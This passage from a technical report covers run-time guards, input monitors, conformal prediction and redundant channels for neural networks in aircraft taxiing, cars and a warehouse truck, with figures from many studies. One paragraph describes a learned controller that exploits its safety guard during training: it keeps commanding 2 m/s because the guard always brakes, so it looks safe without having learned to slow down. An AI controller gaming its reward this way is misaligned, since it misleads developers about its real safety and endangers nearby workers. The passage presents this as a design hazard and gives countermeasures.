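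*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without the network. Engineers from Collins Aerospace and its partners added them in a project for the US defence research agency DARPA. One monitor uses GPS, another detects the centreline with conventional image processing, and the third uses inertial sensors. The guard relies on the monitor with the highest confidence and commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

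To test the guard, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. In one test they trained it only on morning images and ran the aircraft at 4 p.m., and in another they trained it only on afternoon images and ran the aircraft at noon. The guard intervened both times to keep the aircraft safe. These tests show that it can catch a known, persistent defect, but they do not provide a failure rate. Cofer also raises the more general question of whether the monitors and back-up are easier to verify than the network.

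*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard built by researchers from NASA Ames, Boeing and two universities. The guard looks for patterns in the network's internal values that are associated with large errors. If it finds one, the system takes another image, and after several rejections in a row it stops or enters another safe mode.

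| | All images | Images the guard accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position classified correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading classified correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Aircraft far to the left, but reported on the centreline | 38% | 32% |
| Aircraft far to the right, but reported on the centreline | 24% | 23% |

The last two rows matter most for safety, because an aircraft near the edge needs to steer back. The guard rejected 18% of the images but hardly reduced this error on the right-hand side.

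Păsăreanu and colleagues put these error rates into a simplified model of the aircraft's movement and found that the guard made the whole system safer. A hand calculation from their published figures gives an aircraft that starts on the centreline about a 1.0% chance of exceeding the heading limit within its first two steering decisions without the guard, and about 0.4% with it. This is a useful improvement, but not enough for a safety function. The model treats successive errors as independent. If rejections were independent too, three in a row would occur with probability 0.18³, or about 0.6%, but successive images look alike, so a real aircraft would probably have to stop more often.

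A guard can also switch to another network. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann use two networks, one with a small bias on one side of the centreline and the other with large errors on the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, their monitor first checks whether the other can take over, and uses the conventional fallback only if neither is good enough. They also specify rules against abrupt transitions and repeated switching.

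Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan at NASA Ames. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the tests were part of a project with EASA to establish requirements for safety-related AI. According to Boeing (2025), pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, as they do with an autopilot in flight. Because the pilots are a further safeguard, a successful trial does not show that the system would be safe without them.

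### A guard over fighter pilots

The best-known guard in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continuously predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it flies the recovery and then returns control. By the early 2020s, it had been credited with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

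Auto GCAS works on the same principle as a predictive filter, intervening only when recovery is almost too late. This keeps it from interfering with pilots who fly low on purpose and would probably distrust a system that intervened early. Its success is good evidence that a guard can work without a model of how the controller it supervises makes decisions. The evidence is weaker for cars or the warehouse truck, because Auto GCAS can look up terrain on a map, whereas people move and have to be detected.

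### Trials on robots

Nesti and colleagues also tested a guard on a wheeled rover in a corridor. A neural network chose the rover's speed and direction, while the guard used only lidar distances. As the rover approached an obstacle, the guard limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor.

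The guard prevented a collision when the rover was driven towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When a cardboard box was thrown in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swerved more, but the guard slowed it and it finished the course. The uneventful runs provide little evidence about the guard's speed limits, because the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s, which was within them.

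Jäger and colleagues tested their Simplex system on a path-following robot, first in two kinds of simulation and then on physical hardware. The system kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples made errors. Both hardware studies show that guards can run fast enough on small computers and handle selected faults. Estimating how often the guards fail would require many more trials, chosen to represent normal use.

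The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS worked with the technology company Hitachi to develop a guard for industrial robots. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece without hitting a person who entered its workspace. The arm used a motion planner trained with reinforcement learning. The engineers listed the ways the AI could cause harm and added measures to protect, monitor and check the planner.

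The designs were compared in 10,000 simulated scenarios on how often the arm avoided harm and how often it completed its task. Each safeguard improved safety, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. In some scenarios, the guard intervened even though the planner would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

### Learned and conventional driving software side by side

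Carmakers can combine a learned driving system with a conventional one. Nvidia's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, for example, uses an end-to-end learned system for the main driving task and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. An assessor of any such design should ask which system prevails when the two disagree. The assessor should also ask whether the conventional system has its own perception, because if both use the same list of detected objects, neither will respond to a pedestrian missing from that list.

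Automatic emergency braking would be a simple conventional guard, and US rules will require it on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt it is enough. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems gave some protection against running into the car ahead, but none against side-on crashes at junctions. Abrupt braking is also not the best response to every danger.

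One proposal adds a layer between the learned driver and the emergency brake, similar to one in nuclear power stations. There, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, the middle layer could also use AI. If the main system classified an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency brake would register only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. A cautious middle layer could change lanes before that happened. The developers would claim that this layer makes emergency braking rarer, but would not claim safety credit for it.

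Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several conventional guards for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and cameras with speed control on motorways. Another component then has to recognise the conditions and select the right guard, and the developers have to assure that component too.

### When a guard does not help

A guard can be so strict that the learned component adds nothing. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make the system behave like the limiter. If the truck's guard limited it to 1 m/s everywhere, in case somebody stepped out a metre ahead, the truck would be safer, but a network that chooses the best speed would have almost no choice left. Developers may be tempted to loosen the limits to avoid needless stops. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would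 have caused many false stops. They justified the smaller zones on the grounds that the network normally drove the rover slowly, so the zones would need checking again if somebody installed a network that drove faster.

Other systems, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe state to fall back on. A car can also lack one, because stopping in the fast lane creates a new hazard. Scarbro and Mangal count a run as "stuck" if their shield blocks every action, and report stuck runs separately from safe runs and failures. This is sensible because blocking every action keeps a system safe only if doing nothing is safe.

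A learned controller may also learn to rely on its guard. Suppose the truck's developers train the controller with the guard active and reward it only for fast deliveries. The controller can learn to command 2 m/s all the time, because the guard always brakes for people. The truck then appears safe in training, although the controller has not learned to slow down.

If one person an hour enters the truck's path and the guard fails once in 100,000 demands, a controller that slows in time for 99% of people gives 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A controller that leaves all the braking to the guard gives 10⁻⁵, ten times the SIL 2 limit. The developers can discourage this reliance by subtracting reward each time the guard intervenes during training, and they can check for it by running the trained controller in a simulator with the guard switched off.

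## Detecting inputs the model cannot handle

If the truck relies on its camera network to detect what the laser scanner misses, the developers also need a warning when the network is likely to be wrong. A run-time monitor can give this warning by checking the network's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation.

### Why a wrong answer can have a high score

Because the truck's training labels are all 0 or 1, the loss on an image with a person keeps falling as the score p approaches 1. Training therefore pushes scores towards 0 or 1 even when the network already classifies the image correctly. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, give this as the reason such networks are overconfident.

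The network's last step turns a sum a into a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ).

A sum of 5 gives a score of 0.993, and a sum of −5 gives 0.007. The sum depends on how strongly the image shows the features the network uses, not on whether the image resembles the training data. A worker wrapped in grey packing film might get a score of 0.007, the same as an empty aisle.

Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the images with a score of 0.9 contain a person. Dividing a by a constant chosen on separate data can improve calibration. Dividing by 2 lowers the score of 0.993 to 0.92. This makes the scores better calibrated on average but leaves their order unchanged, so an image of a missed person that scored lower than an image of an empty aisle still scores lower. The constant may also be wrong in conditions that the separate data did not include.

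### Kinds of monitor

| What the monitor checks | Example in the truck | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The light level is below the stated minimum | Covers only conditions that somebody listed |
| Distance from the training data | The image is far darker than the training images | The network may cope with unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones |
| Internal activations | Values inside the network are outside their usual range | Developers must refit it whenever they retrain the network |
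| Disagreement within an ensemble | Five separately trained networks give very different scores | All five may make the same mistake |
| Calibrated uncertainty | The score is close to the braking threshold | Misses confident errors |
| Outputs over time | A tracked person vanishes in the middle of an aisle | Cannot help if the network never detected the person |

A simple distance monitor can measure a single property, such as brightness. If the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 160 is four standard deviations from the average. More elaborate monitors measure distance across many properties or use a second network to estimate how unusual the image is. SMIRK, a pedestrian braking demonstrator, contains a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

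A common activation monitor records the lowest and highest value of each internal quantity during training, and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) improved such a monitor by setting the ranges without the training images that the network got wrong, which tend to be outliers that widen them. The monitor then caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, with no noticeable increase in false alarms.

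### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which one of the shields for imperfect perception used, returns a set of answers instead of a single one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version:

1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, calculate s = 1 − the score that the network gave the correct answer.
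3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the values of s from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new image, keep every answer with a score of at least 1 − q.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, q is the 90th value. Suppose it is 0.7, so that the set includes every answer with a score of at least 0.3. An image that scores 0.6 for "person" and 0.4 for "clear" gets both answers, and the truck should brake. One that scores 0.05 for "person" gets only "clear". The guarantee is

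P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

It holds for any model, however bad, although a bad model produces sets too large to be useful.

The probability is an average over all images, which can be misleading. Suppose 1% of the truck's images contain a person and α is 0.001. The sets could leave out "person" for one in ten of those images and still meet the guarantee, if they always included the correct label for empty aisles. The developers can avoid this by calibrating only on images that contain people. To keep α at 0.001, they then need at least 999 such images. With exactly 999, q is the largest value of s, so a single calibration image of an empty aisle wrongly labelled "person" could make the truck brake for almost everything.

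The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent images taken under the same conditions meet this requirement, but winter images do not if the developers calibrated in summer. A change in how often each answer is the correct one is also enough to break the guarantee, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows by resampling its test data.

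Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated a score threshold at which a road-object detector should miss at most 20% of objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions restored the 20% limit, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 nonexistent objects per image. A car would also have to recognise the conditions to pick the right threshold, and the paper's camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog.

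It is hard to predict how much a change in the data will degrade conformal prediction. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) follows eight supply-chain prediction tasks into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets containing the correct answer fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests for changed data flagged all eight tasks, so they did not show which ones had failed.

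Drift can also make prediction sets too cautious. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), sets calibrated on slow traffic to be right 90% of the time were right 99.8% of the time for fast traffic, which follows straighter paths. Sets calibrated on fast traffic would probably have been right less than 90% of the time for slow traffic.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

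Suppose 1% of the truck's images are unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of these and 5% of the others. Of 10,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. If only one image in a thousand were unfamiliar, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

The same effect probably contributed to the results in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a monitor trained to predict whether a driving model's planned path would lead to a collision. With the monitor set to catch half the collisions, between 46.5% and 63.1% of its alarms were correct on recorded real drives, depending on the driving model. At the same detection rate, 95% were correct in simulated scenarios designed to be dangerous, where about half of the samples were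 collisions.

A monitor that checks every frame can also raise many false alarms. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would stop the truck about every 100 seconds. Limiting false stops to one per eight-hour shift would require a rate of about 0.0003%.

The developers can filter the alarms by having the truck stop only after several flagged frames in a row. The table is based on the assumption that the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of frames.

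| Flagged frames needed | Time between false stops, frames independent | Time between false stops, errors in runs of ten frames | Added delay | Extra distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | None | None |
| 2 in a row | 28 hours | 17 minutes | 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| 3 in a row | 3.2 years | 17 minutes | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |

If errors are independent, requiring three frames almost eliminates false stops but adds 40 cm of travel before the system stops. As with missed people, extra frames do not help against errors that persist, such as a reflection on the floor that triggers the monitor for a whole second, so the developers need to measure false alarms on continuous video. Requiring three frames also makes real alarms less certain. If the monitor has an independent 95% chance of flagging each frame of an unfamiliar scene, it flags all of the first three only 86% of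 the time.

### FAME and rules about outputs

Engineers can write rules for a network's outputs in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework that turns such rules into small monitoring programs. Yang and Wang tested a rule that, while any object classified as a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the network must detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

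Yang and Wang tested the monitor on the YOLOv4 detector in the CARLA driving simulator. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. They made another 100 difficult with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of these without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those 31 failures (93.5%). The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

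With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. If each run lasted a minute, a false stop could then occur about every 28 minutes. Some of the 29 failures were mild. In one, the detector's confidence fell to 0.6 for three frames, but the detector never lost the pedestrian.

In the two missed failures, the detector classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so a rule about pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang suggest a further rule that a real pedestrian must never have the label "statue", but this can be checked only in a simulator, where the real pedestrians are known. The monitor also depended on the detector when it flagged a pedestrian's disappearance in glare, because the detector had found that person beforehand. If the person had first stepped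 out during the glare, the monitor would have had nothing to check. The experiment therefore does not show that FAME can catch people whom the network never detects, which is the truck's main danger. Yang and Wang limit their claims to one simulator, one detector and one kind of rule.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should be evaluated on how well it detects the network's errors, rather than on how well it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the test many researchers use. In one of their examples, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

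They also calculated that, when unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would still have missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also got familiar images wrong. The detector would have done worse on images altered by blur, brightness changes or deliberate attacks. When they compared six real monitors in 54 test scenarios, the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting the network's errors.

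The distinction is still in dispute. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes to an image, such as artefacts in a medical scan, should raise an alarm even though the subject is the same, because the model's answer should not be trusted. For the truck, a failed lamp might be harmless or might hide a kneeling worker from the network, and only testing the network in that light can show which.

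*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in simulated landing images. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images. The third, calculated here from the first two, shows the errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

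| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image brightness, saturation, entropy and edges | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal activations | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they needlessly rejected 31% of all images. The image monitor was hardly better than chance at finding errors. The comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which enforces the stated operating conditions whether or not the network makes an error.

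Results on degraded images were erratic. When Dario and colleagues added slight noise, the image monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was right on two thirds of them. With moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of these errors, fewer than random rejection would have. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, two of the monitors compared also improved safety no more than one that raised alarms at random.

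Other recent benchmarks use AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen case that should trigger an alarm than to one that should not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats familiar objects in an altered style as normal and new kinds of object as unfamiliar. Fourteen other detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.69, and the paper's method scored 0.80. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), detectors that relied on information about the training data fell to about 0.5 when conditions such as weather or lighting changed in both familiar and unfamiliar images.

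Developers also cannot choose a detector from published comparisons alone. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. Some road benchmarks are tiny. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) uses one with 60 images. By the 3/p rule, even a perfect result on 60 independent images would show only that the error rate is below about 5%. The truck's developers should compare candidate monitors on their own network's errors and repeat the comparison after retraining. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* reports that small changes in a network's parameters can greatly alter how well its monitor works.

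Access to a network's internal values may add little to a monitor's ability to predict the network's errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on two driving models. For a model that maps lanes, a monitor that used internal values scored 0.780, and one that used outputs scored 0.825. For a model that plans paths, a monitor that used internal values scored 0.868, and one that used the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command scored 0.924. Adding the internal values to the other information brought no clear improvement. If this holds more widely, a buyer could monitor a supplier's network without access to its internal values.

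### After an alarm

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses to an alarm: stopping, switching to a redundant component such as a back-up controller, and continuing with reduced performance. The truck could combine two of these by slowing to 1 m/s after one flagged frame and stopping after three. A false alarm that only slows the truck does little harm, so slowing can be triggered easily. But if the camera network has missed a person, slowing down protects them only if they have time to step aside or another sensor, such as the scanner, can still stop the truck.

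Xiong and colleagues tested the simplest response, braking to a standstill, and found that it reduced one driving model's collision rate in the dangerous simulated scenarios from 63.9% to 23.7%. Those scenarios are a poor guide to how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

The developers also have to decide how the truck starts again. If an unfamiliar banner stopped it, the banner will still be in view. Somebody could check the aisle and release the truck, but with a false stop every 100 seconds they would have to do this 36 times an hour, and would probably soon stop checking.

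The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 recommends collecting performance data in service and considering action if the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer hold. A rising alarm rate can be an early sign of drift, but it does not measure how much worse the predictions have become, as the pandemic example shows. The team therefore still has to label some recent images and measure the errors.

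### Claiming credit under ISO 26262

ISO 26262's software requirements already cover monitors. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that the standard includes plausibility checks and external monitoring as error-detection methods, and graceful degradation as an error-handling method. These methods generally work for learned components too, but classifying a monitor under them does not quantify how much it reduces risk.

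For hardware, the standard uses diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that built-in checks detect. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose measuring the same share for a network. Developers would define specific faults, such as "pedestrian missed", set an alarm threshold, and count how many of these faults in a test set trigger the alarm. They argue that the analogy with hardware is justified because a network's errors are unpredictable.

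If c is the coverage and p the probability of missing a person, then

dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × p × (1 − c),

provided that every alarm comes in time and the response always works. With one demand an hour and p = 0.001, a coverage of 90% gives 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Reaching the truck's target of 10⁻⁶ takes 99.9%.

Demonstrating such a figure is as hard as testing the network directly. To show 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, the monitor must flag 2,995 misses by the network in a row. A network that misses one person in a thousand would need about three million encounters to produce that many misses. Even showing 90% coverage takes 29 misses, or about 29,000 encounters. The developers could provoke misses with fog or a dirty lens, but the result would then apply only to misses of that kind.

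Yang and Wang suggest another route, ASIL decomposition, in which a monitor developed to ASIL B helps a network to fulfil an ASIL D function. Decomposition requires the two parts to be sufficiently independent, but their monitor reads the network's own labels. ISO 26262 also pairs an ASIL B part with another ASIL B part, so the network would still have to meet ASIL B. A practitioner interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) objected to this general approach, saying that "safety is now moved from the model to the monitor".

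## Using redundant channels and protecting against hardware faults

A monitor that reads the camera network's outputs will rarely catch a person the network failed to detect. A second channel with its own sensor and software can, provided it does not miss the same people. Redundancy also protects against random hardware failures. Identical channels can provide this protection, because a particle that flips a bit in one computer does not affect the other. However, two identical networks that receive the same image will make the same errors, such as failing to detect a man in a grey coat.

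### Voting between channels

Suppose each of the truck's channels misses one person in a thousand and causes one false stop per eight-hour shift. The table compares four braking rules. In the third column, 5% of each channel's misses are common to all channels. The last column assumes that false alarms are brief and independent.

| The truck brakes if a person is reported by | People missed, channels independent | People missed, 5% of misses shared | False stops per shift |
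|---|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Either of two channels | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 2 |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | Almost none |
| At least two of three channels | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 19,000 | Almost none |

Braking on either report suits the truck because it is safe when stationary. In the 1980s, a railway signalling system in Gothenburg similarly turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers more often need three channels or a separate back-up.

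The third column follows from a simple formula. If each channel misses a person with probability p, and a share β of those misses is common to both, then

P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the two terms are 0.00005 and 0.0000009. Both channels miss the same person in about 5 cases per 100,000, which is about fifty times the truck's target of one in a million. Shared misses account for 98% of the total, so a third channel that shares them too would hardly help. Even if the developers made each channel ten times better, β would have to fall below 1% to meet the target.

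Engineers call β the beta factor when they apply it to common-cause hardware failures, in which one cause defeats several channels. For the truck, β is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the channels share less than 5% of their misses, the team would have to observe 59 people whom the camera channel misses, and the other channel would have to detect all of them. That takes about 59,000 encounters, or 2,000 hours at one staged encounter every two minutes. For much lower failure rates, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment could justify assuming independence.

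### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence used conventional software and N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

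Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed together far more often than others. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on all of those tests, so it would have been useless as a second channel. Another pair failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected by chance. Knowing only that different people had written the programs, nobody could have predicted which pair would fail together more often.

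The shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not find the specification at fault.

The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor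 differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared faults.

Cost was another obstacle to N-version programming, but language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with them. It is doubtful that the versions differ enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they are more likely to give the same answer if they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models were also more likely to agree when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as capability increases, and its preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to reverse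 this trend.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These results come from question answering and forecasting. They suggest that programs generated by different models could also share faults, but they don't measure how often that happens.

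### How often object detectors err together

Nagao and Machida (2026) provide evidence closer to the truck's problem in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They ran seven object detectors on images from the CARLA driving simulator and recorded which detectors were right about each object. The last column of the table, calculated here from the other two, gives the average share of a detector's errors that its partner also made. Errors include both misses and false detections.

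| Pair of detectors | At least one right | Both right | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 92.9% | 67.8% | 36% |
| FCOS and YOLOv8n | 92.2% | 72.9% | 45% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 84.7% | 72.5% | 72% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 85.5% | 76.8% | 77% |

These detectors were wrong about 20% of the time, so independent detectors would have shared about 20% of their errors by chance. Even so, the formula for two channels gives a β of about a quarter for the best pair. Two truck channels with the same β would both miss one person in 4,000, which is 250 times the target rate.

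Nagao and Machida conclude that pairs of models with different architectures cover each other's errors better. The two YOLO models, which belong to the same family, fit that pattern, but SSD shared 72% of its errors with YOLOv8n despite having a different architecture. Developers therefore have to measure the overlap in errors for each pair they are considering.

A second model helped about as much as four extra cameras. With one model and five cameras mounted within 60 cm of the centre, at least one result was right for 90.3% of objects. Two models using only the centre camera reached 90.4%.

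The size of this benefit depended on the voting rule. The best single detector had a mean average precision of 0.588. Combining four detectors and keeping any object reported by at least half of them raised the score to 0.609, a small gain for four times the computation. Adding a fifth detector lowered the score to 0.559, and requiring all five to agree lowered it further to 0.410.

### Making channels differ

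The easiest way to get several networks is to train the same architecture several times from different random weights, then average the scores or take a vote. Disagreement within such a group, called an ensemble, can also serve as an alarm. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes separately trained networks as unlikely to be wrong on the same cases, which is hard to reconcile with the overlaps Nagao and Machida measured. Elsewhere, it notes that images altered to deceive one network often deceive others with different architectures, and it recommends combining redundancy with diversity in the development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors and type of AI.

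Training the truck's two networks on different data would help if only one dataset lacked kneeling people, but not if both did. In that case the networks would agree, so comparing their outputs would not expose the gap. Knight and Leveson needed a reference program for the same reason, and the truck's team needs another source to establish where people actually were. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures, object by object, where camera and lidar detectors disagree. These measurements can show developers which conditions affect one sensor more than the other, but they cannot reveal a person whom both detectors missed.

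A different type of sensor removes more of the common causes of failure. A radar doesn't depend on the contrast between a coat and the shelving, so it may detect the man whom the camera network misses. But a rack can still hide somebody from both sensors, a power failure can disable both, and one overloaded computer can delay both results. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that combining sensors can fail when something degrades them together, or when frozen or late data reach the software that merges the measurements. Dirt and wear can also make a sensor's output resemble that of an ordinary cluttered scene, so the software may accept a false measurement as real.

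### ASIL decomposition and its condition

ISO 26262 gives credit for redundancy through decomposition. Developers can divide an ASIL D requirement between two elements that each fulfil it, in one of three ways: ASIL B and ASIL B, ASIL C and ASIL A, or ASIL D and ordinary quality management. IEC 61508 has a comparable rule for systematic failures, which lets two elements together support a claim one level higher than either could alone.

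To show that the elements are independent enough, developers have to analyse common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and cascading failures, in which a fault in one element disturbs the other. Decomposition allows each element to be developed less rigorously, but ISO 26262 still applies the original integrity level's hardware targets to the complete function.

The split between ASIL D and quality management is the most useful one for a neural network because a conventional guard takes the whole ASIL D requirement and the network carries none of it. In the other splits, the developers must justify both an ASIL for the network and the network's independence from its partner. The overlap between detectors is direct evidence against that independence, so it belongs in the analysis of dependent failures.

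*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke et al., 2026) proposes building redundancy into a single large model. In this design, each kind of sensor has its own encoder, which turns the sensor's data into a list of numbers in a common format. A transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to combine, merges the lists, and decoders use the result to locate objects or produce driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder should still supply enough information for the car to continue with reduced performance.

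Kirchner and colleagues did not test the design, and they leave verifying the encoders' independence to future work. All channels share the parts that merge and decode the data, so a fault there can make them all fail. The channels are even less independent in the implementation they outline, which projects the lidar measurements onto the camera's image and combines the two before a single vision transformer processes them. A misaligned camera could then corrupt the lidar data as well. The design may make perception more robust, but it does not yet provide the independence that decomposition requires.

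### How a flipped bit spreads

A hardware fault can corrupt a neural network's result even when the network would otherwise have been right. High-energy particles, such as neutrons from cosmic rays, can flip a bit in a chip without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a soft error.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. A common 16-bit number format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the power of two) and ten for the fraction. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it to 0.5005, which will almost never matter, but flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

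The location of the bit determines how long the error lasts:

- **Weight:** The error stays in memory and can affect every image until the computer reloads the weights.
- **Activation:** An activation is an intermediate value calculated for one image, so the error normally disappears with the next image.
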